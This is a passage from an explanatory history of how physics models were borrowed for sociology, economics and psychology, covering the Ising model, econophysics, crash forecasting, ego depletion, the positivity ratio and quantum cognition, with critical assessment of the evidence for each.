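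## 1970–2015: Phase transitions in crowds and conserved money in markets

From the 1970s, physicists increasingly applied their own methods to society instead of leaving economists and psychologists to borrow them. They brought two ideas in particular from the physics of magnets and gases: many small interactions can suddenly change the state of a whole system, and the fixed total of a quantity affects how the parts of a system share it. *The politics of physicists' social models* (Jensen, 2019) reports that by 2019 physics journals were publishing about 800 articles a year on social and economic topics.

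### Magnets and the Ising model

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's collective state as a condition varies smoothly. Water boils at 100 °C, and iron stops being a magnet at about 770 °C, its critical temperature. AI researchers now also use the term for abrupt changes during model training. An order parameter is a measured number that distinguishes one phase from the other. For iron it is the magnetization, which depends on how many of the atoms' tiny magnets point the same way. Magnetization is positive below the critical temperature and zero above it.

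In the 1920s the German physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising modelled a magnet as a grid of spins, each either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, an arrangement with total energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A spin with three neighbours pointing up and one pointing down is therefore e^(4J/kT) times as likely to point up as down. When kT is 40J, this ratio is about 1.1, and heat keeps the grid disordered. When kT is J, the ratio is about 55, and nearly all the spins line up.

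Ising solved the model for a single line of spins, found no phase transition, and wrongly concluded that a grid would not have one either. In 1944 Lars Onsager proved that a very large square grid has a phase transition, at a critical temperature given by kT = 2.269J. Five percent below that temperature, the magnetization is still 83 percent of its maximum. One percent below, it is 69 percent, and at the critical temperature it is zero.

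Physicists have a good reason to use the model even though it is far too simple to describe a real magnet in detail. Near the critical temperature, the magnetization and several other quantities follow power laws, and many different magnets and fluids have the same exponents. Physicists explain this by replacing each block of spins, such as a block of nine, with one spin that points the way most of them do. Repeating this step removes most of the differences between materials, and systems that end up alike form a universality class. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Model templates within and between disciplines*, point out that nobody has a comparable justification for using the model on people.

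### Catastrophe theory and prison riots

The French mathematician René Thom studied sudden jumps more generally. His catastrophe theory classifies the ways in which a smooth change in conditions can make an equilibrium disappear, so that a system has to move to another. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied it to subjects from stock markets to war, usually with an equation called the cusp:

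x³ − bx − a = 0.

In Zeeman's model of prison disturbances, x is the level of disorder relative to some middling level, a is tension and b is alienation. If b is 0, disorder rises smoothly with tension. If b is 3, disorder stays low until tension reaches 2, and then x jumps from −1 to 2. When tension falls, disorder stays high until tension drops to −2, so returning to the level of tension at which a riot began would not end it.

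Zeeman and several colleagues tried to connect this prediction with data from Gartree, an English prison that had a riot in 1972. They estimated tension and alienation from records such as the numbers of inmates who reported sick or were in segregation. In a 1977 article in *Nature*, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked this and other applications of catastrophe theory, partly because they considered such quantities spurious. Thom's theorem also allows any smooth stretching or bending of the axes, so it cannot predict how many sick inmates should precede a riot. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), Sussmann and Zahler used a model of war as their main example and called its catastrophes "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

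Defenders replied that a qualitative model can still suggest what to look for, such as a riot that outlasts its cause. They also pointed to the theory's successes in optics and in the engineering of buckling beams, where the forces are known. From the late 1970s, statisticians developed ways to fit the cusp to noisy data and compare it with simpler models. These are good replies to a dismissal of the whole theory, but they don't justify the prison model, because one prison's records for one year cannot show that disorder follows a cusp rather than some other curve.

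### How a spin became an opinion

Physicists turn the Ising model into a model of opinion by letting +1 and −1 stand for two opinions, such as support for either of two parties. J becomes the pressure to agree with one's neighbours, and kT covers everything else that makes people's choices unpredictable. Below the critical temperature, a majority forms even if nothing outside the group favours either side. But only the ratio J/kT affects the result, and no instrument measures social temperature separately from social pressure.

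In the voter model, which is simpler still, agents take turns copying the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia et al., 2013) adds random changes of mind and lets people copy others both where they live and where they work. With a suitable amount of randomness, this version reproduced the spread of vote shares between counties in American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It also reproduced how the similarity between counties declines with distance, which is better evidence because the pattern follows partly from commuting data. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022) reports that a related model fits the distribution of vote shares in three Lithuanian elections, but neither model's fit helps to predict who will win.

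Departures from the expected pattern in election statistics can also help detect fraud. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes research in which an unusually high number of extreme results pointed to possible fraud. Quetelet used similar reasoning when he inferred that conscripts were avoiding the army from a dent in the curve of their heights.

A model could reproduce totals like these and still be wrong about individuals. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) therefore tested a voter model with "zealots", who never change their minds, on Twitter users during the 2017 French presidential election. The model's predictions agreed closely with the users' actual political leanings and identified pairs of users who thought alike. But people also choose to connect with others who already agree with them, so their connections would reveal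 a lot about their opinions even if no one had persuaded anyone else.

### Why sociologists were unimpressed

Schweitzer (2018), in *Sociophysics*, observes that voters in the voter model copy others rather than vote. In Schweitzer's view, models that reproduce phase transitions and scaling laws may teach readers a lot about statistical physics but little about society. Sociologists already knew that people influence one another, and wanted to know who influences whom and why.

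The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows what a very simple model can contribute. Jensen describes a version in which a city's blocks are 40 percent full on average. Each person's satisfaction is 1 in a half-full block and falls steadily to 0 as the block becomes empty or full. People move only if it makes them more satisfied. Everyone could have a satisfaction of 1 if four-fifths of the blocks were half full and the rest were empty. Instead, people end up in blocks that are 71 percent full, with a satisfaction of 0.59, while the other blocks stand empty. This happens because movers ignore their effect on their neighbours, and nobody wants to be the first to move into an empty block.

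Jensen and colleagues proved this with a quantity that resembles free energy in physics. Each move raises the quantity by exactly as much as the mover gains, so people stop moving when it can rise no further. The proof shows that people can produce crowding that none of them wants. The same reasoning shows that a city can be ethnically segregated even if its residents aren't strongly prejudiced. But Jensen says it doesn't explain the segregation of any actual city, where rents, laws and discrimination also matter.

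Jensen objects more broadly that people are not "social atoms". An atom keeps its identity in a chemical reaction because changing its nucleus would take far more energy, whereas people's beliefs and aims come largely from their dealings with others. This is a strong reason to doubt models that assume fixed preferences over long periods, but it matters much less over the minute or so that people need to leave a theatre.

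Pedestrian models have been among the more successful ones. In a typical version, a person who wants to walk at 1.3 metres per second but has slowed to 0.8 accelerates at 1 metre per second per second, and nearby people and walls add accelerations in other directions. These "social forces" have units and a rule for addition, both of which Lewin's lacked, and researchers can calibrate them by filming crowds. Engineers use the models to plan buildings and escape routes. Schweitzer's other examples are forecasts of how epidemics spread through air traffic and models of emotion in online discussions, whose assumptions researchers tested against data. Physicists contributed methods to all of these, but the evidence for the models comes from observations of people rather than their resemblance to magnets.

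### A gas of money

When molecules in a gas collide, they exchange energy, but the total stays the same. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, treated trade in the same way. In the version that Bradley and Thébault describe, two randomly chosen people pool their money and split it at random. If one has 50 dollars and the other 150, they might leave with 30 and 170. Everyone can start with the same amount, but after many such meetings the distribution settles into an exponential curve,

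P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T),

where P(m) is the probability density at an amount of money m, and T is the average amount per person.

The exponential curve is stable because trades conserve money. The probability of finding two people with m₁ and m₂ is proportional to e^(−m₁/T) × e^(−m₂/T) = e^(−(m₁+m₂)/T). This depends only on their combined money, so every way of dividing a given sum between them is equally likely, and another random split leaves the distribution unchanged. The exponential also has the greatest Shannon entropy of any distribution with a given average, so applying Jaynes's rule would give the same result.

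The share of people with more than m dollars is e^(−m/T), where T is the average amount per person. If the average is 100 dollars, 37 percent of people have more than 100, about 5 percent have more than 300, and half have less than 69. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko call T the temperature, though it is measured in dollars. They obtained the same curve in models where people exchanged one dollar at a time and where firms borrowed money, paid workers and sold goods.

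However, the exponential distribution depends on how people trade as well as on the total staying fixed. Suppose the loser of each exchange pays a third of their own money. Two people with 90 dollars each then have 60 and 120. If the winner loses the next exchange, they have 100 and 80, so reversing the roles does not restore the original amounts. The total is still fixed under this rule, but very few people end up with almost nothing, and the distribution is no longer exponential. Taxes that pay for equal subsidies have a similar effect.

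Drăgulescu and Yakovenko could not easily find data on money as they defined it, so researchers have mostly compared the exponential curve with incomes and wealth. Bradley and Thébault report that the curve fits roughly the bottom 80 to 90 percent of real wealth distributions. It fits the top badly, since the richest 1 percent have 5.6 percent of the total in an exponential distribution but own about 30 percent of household wealth in the United States. Physicists who study economies, who call themselves econophysicists, usually describe the top of the distribution with a power law instead.

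The exponential curve fits most people's incomes well, but this only weakly supports the model, which assumes that people exchange a fixed total of money. Income is a yearly flow, not a stock that people divide among themselves, so the fixed total cannot explain why incomes would follow the curve. The assumption also fails for wealth, which includes houses and shares, whose prices change without anyone trading. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko themselves warned against confusing money with wealth, since material wealth is not conserved.

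### Whether money is conserved

In 2006 Gallegati, Keen and two other economists sympathetic to econophysics published a critique of it, *Worrying trends in econophysics*. They complained that physicists ignored existing work in economics, used weak statistics and expected universal laws in too many places. Their most serious objection was to models in which people only exchange things. In an industrial economy, they wrote, "income is most definitely not conserved", because production creates it. For example, a baker who turns $2 worth of flour into bread worth $5 has not taken the extra $3 from anyone.

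Yakovenko replies in *Statistical mechanics of money, debt, and energy consumption* (2010) that baking bread doesn't create money. The 5 dollars a customer pays for the bread existed before the sale, and ordinary people and firms cannot print more. This is correct, and it justifies the model's conserved total with a bookkeeping rule.

Credit complicates the assumption that money is conserved. If a bank lends someone 50 dollars by adding them to an account, economists count the new deposit as money, so the total rises. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko also count the debt, as −50, so their total is unchanged. Debt still changes the distribution of money. If everyone can owe up to 80 dollars, the temperature in their model rises from 100 to 180, and 12 percent of people have more than 300 dollars, though the average is still 100. When they simulated a bank that charged and paid interest, the system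 never settled down, and either the bank or its customers kept losing money, depending on the settings.

Central banks can also create money. *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (2012) compares an economy with a gas that exchanges energy with its surroundings. The gas's total energy is not fixed, but its molecules still follow the exponential law. Routine central bank operations therefore need not disrupt the distribution, though an exceptional intervention might. The comparison does not establish that the distribution persists in a real economy.

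The econophysicists' reply works for money in their narrow sense, but it does not answer Gallegati and colleagues' criticism about income, which is what most of the data describe. McCauley, another physicist, largely agreed with their critique in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, but disputed parts of it and of their proposed remedy. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016), Ormerod, who co-wrote the critique, found that econophysics had added to scientific knowledge but still had little influence on economists and policymakers.

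### Market crashes as critical points

In 2000 Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette proposed that a stock market approaching a crash resembles a magnet approaching its critical temperature. In their model, traders imitate one another much as spins in a magnet align with their neighbors, and a crash happens when a large group suddenly decides to sell.

Their model starts with ordinary financial reasoning. Suppose a crash would cut a share's price by 20 percent and has a 0.5 percent chance of happening on a given day. The price then has to rise by about 0.1 percent a day to compensate investors for the risk. If the chance of a crash doubles, the daily rise must double too, so the price climbs faster as a crash becomes more likely.

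The magnet enters in the next step. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette assumed that the risk grows as a power of the time left before the most likely date of the crash, t_c, just as a magnet's sensitivity to an outside field grows near its critical temperature. They also added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. The resulting equation for the price P at time t is

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ).

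The cosine makes the pattern log-periodic, meaning its peaks are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the remaining time. With ω ≈ 9.06, for example, the cosine peaks 400, 200, 100 and 50 days before t_c. An analyst who sees the gaps between peaks halve can extrapolate to t_c. But the equation has seven adjustable constants, so a good fit to a past crash is weak evidence.

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich therefore recorded its forecasts in advance. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) first published only digital fingerprints of the forecasts, codes that would reveal any later change to the files. In May 2010 the group released all four forecasts, including the less successful ones. Each gave a window with a claimed 60 percent chance of containing the end of a bubble.

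| Asset | Forecast window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped around the window; an 11 percent fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | A 13 percent fall began in the window |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | A 12 percent fall began in the window, but the price recovered |

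Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, bonds as a bubble that had ended too early, and cotton as a partial success or failure. Counting gold as a success was generous in hindsight, since by September 2011 its price was over 50 percent higher than at its December 2009 peak.

In a later, larger round in November 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave dates for the end of 25. The group gave at least 15 of these 25 forecasts its best score for timing, on a scale it called "somewhat subjective". But at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major fall within three days of 10 November, the last day of data used for the forecasts. The successes were therefore far from independent, and one general market fall could account for many of them. The group had set out to beat chance but did not calculate how often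 randomly chosen windows would have done as well. Registering forecasts in advance was an excellent way to test the model, but these two rounds do not show that it can predict when crashes will happen.

*Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) defends Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette's model of crashes but rejects part of its analogy with phase transitions. Crashes do not form a universality class as magnets do, because their critical exponents do not agree. The exponents for the 1987 and 1997 crashes differ by less than 5 percent, but the exponent for 1929 is substantially different, and a study of 88 years of the Dow Jones index found no typical value. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette also assumed the power law for the risk of a crash by analogy with magnets, rather than deriving it from how traders behave.

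Jhun and colleagues argue that the model nevertheless explains how a market can crash without important news. If traders imitate their neighbours, groups of traders imitate other groups, and so on, a small disturbance can spread through the whole market. They call this a causal explanation because changing who influences whom could prevent a crash, and they suggest that regulators might use it to do so. However, they assume for the sake of argument that the data support the model. Morrison, in *What Does Econophysics Explain*, asks how much such models can explain when their traders have no motives or intelligence.

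Imitation is a plausible cause of crashes, and economists had studied it without using the physics of magnets. The model adds the claim that a particular network of influence produces log-periodic prices. Sornette cites separate evidence that social networks have roughly the hierarchy the model requires, but he infers the state of the traders' network before a crash from the same prices the model is meant to explain. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure who is copying whom while prices are still rising.

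## 1998–2021: Three tests of borrowed physics in psychology

In 1998 American psychologists proposed that self-control draws on a limited store of energy. In 2005 two researchers used equations for a heated fluid to calculate how many positive emotions people need for each negative one. In 2013 another pair used the probability rules of quantum theory to predict answers to opinion polls. Other researchers have examined all three proposals much more thoroughly than most borrowings from physics.

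### Freud's psychic energy

The idea of mental energy entered psychoanalysis in *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), which Sigmund Freud wrote with Josef Breuer. As a student in Vienna, Freud had spent six years in the laboratory of Ernst Brücke, a physiologist who believed that only physical and chemical forces act in living things. The encyclopedia article *Psychic Energy* traces Freud's concept to the neurophysiology of that time and to Fechner's psychophysics.

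Freud and Breuer wanted to explain symptoms that had no visible physical cause, such as a paralysed arm with healthy nerves. They thought that if a patient could not express a strong emotion, its energy stayed in the nervous system and came out as a symptom. Talking about the original event would release the energy and cure the patient.

Freud also proposed that the mind tends to keep its level of excitation steady, which he called the principle of constancy. The principle is closer to a thermostat than to conservation of energy, since the mind gets rid of any surplus. In 1914 he came nearer to a conservation claim when he wrote that the more libido, or sexual energy, people invest in others, the less they have left for themselves. Testing that would require measuring both amounts and adding them up. Freud had admitted in 1894 that psychic energy behaved like a quantity "though we have no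 means of measuring it", and nobody later found one. An analyst could infer a large amount of energy only from the strong symptoms it was supposed to explain.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained that Freud never considered giving his terms operational definitions, which state how to measure something (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 18*, B. F. Skinner Foundation). The complaint is fair, but a way to measure psychic energy would not by itself have shown that it comes in amounts. The psychoanalyst Robert Waelder planned to warn his colleagues against the concept of psychic energy but ended up defending it, because he could not see how else to explain fatigue and exhaustion.

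### Ego depletion

Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that each act of self-control draws on a limited store of mental energy, leaving less for the next. They called the resulting fatigue "ego depletion", in homage to Freud. In their best-known experiment, 67 hungry students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. The experimenters let some of them eat sweets and told others to eat only radishes. Everyone then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the sweet eaters after 19, and a third group, which had seen no food, after 21.

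Like Lewin's tension, the store had no unit. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that it was blood glucose, which can be measured in grams. They reported that self-control lowered blood glucose and that lemonade with sugar restored people's performance, while artificially sweetened lemonade did not.

The amounts of energy involved make it implausible that self-control noticeably lowers blood glucose. A brain uses about 20 watts. If a hard task raised that by 5 percent for five minutes, it would take an extra 300 joules, which is the energy in about 0.02 grams of sugar. The blood holds about 5 grams, and the liver keeps replacing what is used. Robert Kurzban made a similar argument in 2010. Two years later, Daniel Molden and colleagues measured blood glucose more precisely and found no drop after self-control. They also found that people did better after rinsing their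 mouths with a sugar solution, which supplies almost no fuel.

The broader theory did not depend on glucose, and by 2010 it had a great deal of published support. A pooled analysis that year found an effect size, d, of 0.62, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. The average depleted person therefore did worse than about 73 percent of the comparison group. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results, and later analyses that checked for this bias cast doubt on whether the effect existed.

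Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis therefore organised a replication with a plan published in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) gives results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the task, in which people reacted to the letter "e" in words on a screen, did not first give them a habit to resist. Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory* said that researchers had used this task less than the older ones, but that Baumeister and Vohs probably would not have questioned it after a positive result. They also promised to run their own replication, which was a much better reply than the objection.

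Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion suggested the tasks, and each laboratory chose one of two versions. In one version, everyone crossed out each "e" on a page. Half then continued, while the other half had to follow a complicated new rule about nearby vowels and resist crossing out every "e". Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. In the other version, half the participants wrote a story without the letters A and N, and then everyone answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

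The effect size (d) was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so the average depleted person did worse than about 52 percent of the others. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. These results exclude 30 percent of the participants, mostly for reasons such as too many errors on the first task. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and statistically significant. On the impossible figures, depleted people gave up after 985 seconds on average and the others after 1,012. The difference was 27 seconds, compared with more than 10 minutes in the radish experiment, although a 20-minute limit may have hidden part of the difference in this study.

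The more effortful task had the smaller effect on the task that followed, which counts particularly against the idea of a store that empties with use. People found writing a story without the letters A and N far more effortful than writing an ordinary one (d = 3.09), while they found crossing out with the vowel rule only moderately harder than plain crossing out (d = 0.46). Yet the effect on the next task was 0.01 after the writing and 0.12 after the crossing out. This comparison isn't decisive, because the tasks that followed were different.

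The defenders have some evidence. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, or 0.16 after excluding those who might have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, though only in an exploratory analysis. A true effect of about 0.1 would be compatible with the results of all three projects. It would not show that people have a store of willpower, because boredom or irritation could also make them do slightly worse after a tedious task.

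In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues studied longer periods of effort, giving people hard or easy mental tasks for more than six hours. By the end of the day, the group with hard tasks had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, in part of the prefrontal cortex. They also more often chose a small immediate reward over a larger later one. If this result is confirmed, mental fatigue may come from a substance building up rather than a fuel running out. Baumeister and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the depletion effect was well established, and that people conserve their remaining energy rather than exhaust it. That version is harder to test, because a tired person who performs well may have decided to use the reserve.

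### How fluid convection produced a ratio of 2.9013

In 2005, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the management consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people with between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one would flourish, and everyone else would languish. They said the same numbers held for individuals, couples and groups of any size. Fredrickson's popular 2009 book compared crossing the lower threshold to ice turning into water (Sokal 2015, *Physics envy in psychology*). In 2011, Nick Brown, a master's student in London, became suspicious of the mathematics and wrote to the physicist Alan Sokal.

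Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced the lower number to three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. They are a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dτ = −σX + σY

dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dτ = −bZ + XY

X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, and τ is time in rescaled units. The constants σ and b depend on the fluid and the shape of the flow, while r increases with the temperature difference between bottom and top. A steady circulation is stable only while r is below

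σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1).

With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, this limit is 24.7368. Above it, the flow typically becomes chaotic, meaning it never settles down and tiny initial differences lead to very different motion later.

Losada and a colleague, Emily Heaphy, got from there to emotions in four steps.

1. Observers classified what people said in meetings of 60 business teams, each with eight members. Losada counted strong correlations between members' behaviour, which he called nexi. The averages were 32 for high-performing teams, 22 for medium ones and 18 for low ones. He used these counts as r.
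2. In the fluid's steady circulation, Z equals r − 1. Losada called Z "emotional space".
3. To turn Z into a ratio of positive to negative remarks, Losada and Heaphy subtracted 16, the starting value in their simulation, and divided by b. The ratio was therefore (r − 17) × 3/8.
4. Fredrickson and Losada later inserted the limit for r, and (24.7368 − 17) × 3/8 is 2.9013.

The formula gives 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three kinds of team, close to the reported ratios of 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. But the formula is a straight line with two constants chosen to match the three reported points, which happen to lie almost on a line, so the close fit does not depend on convection.

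The equations describe quantities that change smoothly from moment to moment, but none of the three papers on the model contains a record of X, Y or Z in a real meeting, so the equations were never tested against data. The butterfly-shaped graphs in the papers are simulations of Lorenz's fluid with psychological labels. In one graph, the ratio of positive to negative remarks swings repeatedly between about 10 and 50. X and Y also become negative in the simulations, which is impossible for a ratio of remarks.

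Each constant has its own problem. The starting value of 16 doesn't affect the fluid's long-run behavior, so there was no reason to subtract it. The value σ = 10 comes from Barry Saltzman, who picked it in 1962 purely as an illustration. With σ = 16 the fluid behaves in much the same way, but the threshold for human flourishing becomes 4.17. The value of r depends on team size. If nexi run from one person to another, as Brown and colleagues infer, eight people can have up to 56 and a couple at most 2. The formula then gives the couple an impossible ratio of (2 − 17) × 3/8, or about −5.6.

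Brown and colleagues would have accepted a guessed equation, without a derivation from first principles, if Losada had defined the variables and shown that strong data supported it. Otherwise, researchers have to justify assuming that the variables change without outside influence, chance or memory, and that assumption is very doubtful for people in a meeting.

### What remained of the positivity ratio

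Fredrickson and Losada had also tested the threshold on 188 students, who reported their emotions for 28 days. In the first of two samples, flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 and the others 2.3. In the second, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. In both samples the averages lie on either side of 2.9, but they would also do so if well-being rose steadily with the ratio, without a threshold.

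Because the raw data no longer existed, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, used the published statistics to estimate how widely the students' ratios varied. About 36 percent of the students who were not flourishing must have had ratios above 2.9013, and roughly two in five of the flourishing students had ratios below it. The threshold therefore did not separate the two groups as sharply as the freezing point separates ice from water.

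Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, gave up the mathematics, saying she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to defend it. She kept the claim that higher ratios are better "within bounds", citing new studies, and thought a tipping point still deserved testing. Losada declined to respond in the journal but told The Daily Tar Heel (2013) that data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3. A formal correction withdrew the model and its predictions but not the rest of the 2005 paper.

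Fredrickson was right that the association between higher ratios of positive to negative emotions and better mental health did not depend on Losada's equations, and her critics had not disputed that association. The evidence for a threshold is much weaker. In one study she cited, of 595 Portuguese shop employees, creativity shows no jump at any ratio. In another, even languishing people in middle and old age had average ratios of 3 or more. Some studies found that the benefits level off at high ratios, but Brown and colleagues showed that most of the curve in the Portuguese data disappears when the ratio is replaced by the share of emotions that are positive. On that measure, ratios of 1, 3 and 9 become 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

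A ratio of positive to negative emotions also needs a scale with a true zero, which many questionnaires lack. Someone who averages 4 for positive emotions and 2 for negative ones on a scale from 1 to 5 has a ratio of 2. If the researcher numbers the same answers from 0 to 4, the ratio is 3. The choice of numbering could therefore move this person across a threshold near 3.

Researchers have been slow to drop the threshold of about 3 to 1. *The Role of Adolescents’ Personal and Social Resources* (2021) still describes a switch from languishing to flourishing near that ratio, although it adds that others question any ideal ratio. *From wisdom to efficacy* (2025) uses the positive-to-negative ratio without a threshold and checks its results by subtracting negative from positive scores instead, which is the more sensible practice.

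### Questions that do not commute

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but putting on socks and putting on shoes do not. In quantum theory, some measurements do not commute, because measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another. The order of survey questions can also change the answers. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50 percent yes answers when he came first and 57 percent when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 and 60 percent respectively.

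Quantum cognition applies the probability rules of quantum theory to such answers. It is a formal analogy and does not require the brain to be a quantum computer. In the simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet. Question A has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction at right angles to each other. The chance of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of the answer given.

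Suppose "yes" to A lies at 0 degrees, "yes" to B at 30 degrees and the arrow at 60 degrees. If A comes first, the chance of a yes to A is cos² 60°, or 25 percent. If B comes first, the chance of a yes to B is 75 percent, and a yes moves the arrow to 30 degrees, closer to a yes for A. Averaged over both answers to B, the chance of a yes to A rises to 62.5 percent. But the chance of giving different answers to the two questions is 25 percent in either order.

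Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer proved in 2013 that this last result holds in general, including for states with many more dimensions. With A first on the left and B first on the right, and each pair of answers in the order given, their equality is

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes).

The proof is short. Let A and B now stand for the operations of projecting the arrow onto the two "yes" answers. The chance of two matching answers, when A comes first, is the expected value of

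ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order of the questions can't affect the share of matching or differing answers. The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it assumes that people learn nothing new between the two questions.

The Gallup poll fits very well. Among people who said yes or no to both questions, about 22 percent said yes to one and no to the other, whichever politician came first, although the share saying yes to both rose from 49 to 56 percent when Gore came first. One poll is weak evidence, because with about 500 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of 5 points. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the equality in 2014 on 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 people each. It held up well, as *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) acknowledges,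 although that paper criticises the same models elsewhere. Surveys in which order made no difference add little evidence, because the equality is then true automatically.

The quantum model's prediction about question order failed for a Gallup poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) reports Wang and Busemeyer's explanation that the interviewers gave background information before each question. The prediction assumes that respondents learn nothing new between questions, so the excuse is legitimate. But researchers need to check for such information before they look at the answers, or they could excuse any failure this way.

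### A classical explanation of the same equality

The equality does not require quantum probability. Suppose that 47 percent of people trust both politicians, 5 percent trust only Clinton, 28 percent only Gore and 20 percent neither. Suppose also that a third of people repeat their first answer to the second question, perhaps to seem consistent, and everyone else says what they think. The results, in percent, are close to the poll:

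| Said yes about | Clinton first, poll | Clinton first, repetition | Gore first, poll | Gore first, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Only Clinton | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Only Gore | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
| Neither | 28.9 | 29.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 |

In this model, 33 percent of people see the two politicians differently, and a third of them hide it in either order, which leaves 22 percent who show it. The four starting numbers are chosen to fit, so the table shows that the poll cannot rule out this behavior, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), which applies the test to AI systems, proves that any such model satisfies the equality if repetition is equally common in both orders. If a third of people repeated themselves after Clinton but half did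 after Gore, the shares would be 22 and 16.5 percent, and the equality would fail.

Other tests are harder for the quantum models to pass. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations for the simplest version, the arrow on a flat sheet. One requires a yes to B after a yes to A to be as likely as a yes to A after a yes to B. In the poll, 92 percent of people who had just said yes about Clinton said yes about Gore, but only 74 percent of those who had just said yes about Gore said yes about Clinton. A model of the poll therefore needs more dimensions, which add more adjustable constants.

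The standard models also fail to account for memory. In the arrow example, they predict that 37.5 percent of the people who say yes to A would say no if asked A again right after B. Most people would remember their answer and repeat it. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) describes how Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov solved this with quantum instruments, a more general description of measurement that can account for order effects, repeated answers and the equality together. But quantum instruments can also violate the equality, so a theory that uses them no longer predicts it.

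### What each theory risked

Ego depletion predicted only that one group would do worse than another. A completely false theory would get the direction right by chance in about half of all experiments. Because ego depletion set no minimum effect size, even an effect of 0.06 does not strictly contradict it. The glucose hypothesis was easier to refute because it named a substance that could be measured, and the measurements counted against it.

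The positivity ratio's five-digit prediction sounds very easy to prove wrong, but the comparison of averages that Fredrickson and Losada treated as critical would have supported any threshold between 2.3 and 3.2 in both samples. Plotting each student's well-being against their ratio could have shown that there was no jump at the threshold, but they sorted the students into two groups instead.

Wang and Busemeyer's equality could have failed in any survey where question order changed the answers, and it had no constant that could be adjusted to fit the data. Its success gives pollsters a useful regularity, whether or not quantum probability explains it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test models on results they predict differently, such as how people answer when they are asked the first question again.

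## 2005–2026: The free energy principle as a theory of mind

In 2005 the neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, proposed that the brain's cortex works by minimising a quantity called free energy. By 2010 he had turned this into a theory of the whole brain, and he and his colleagues later extended it to anything that persists, including single cells. In this widest form, the free energy principle holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring what those surroundings are like. Maxwell Ramstead, one of its leading supporters, conceded in the abstract for his 2026 *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* at the University of Twente that in some respects the principle "has yet to live up to the hype".

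### Surprise and variational free energy

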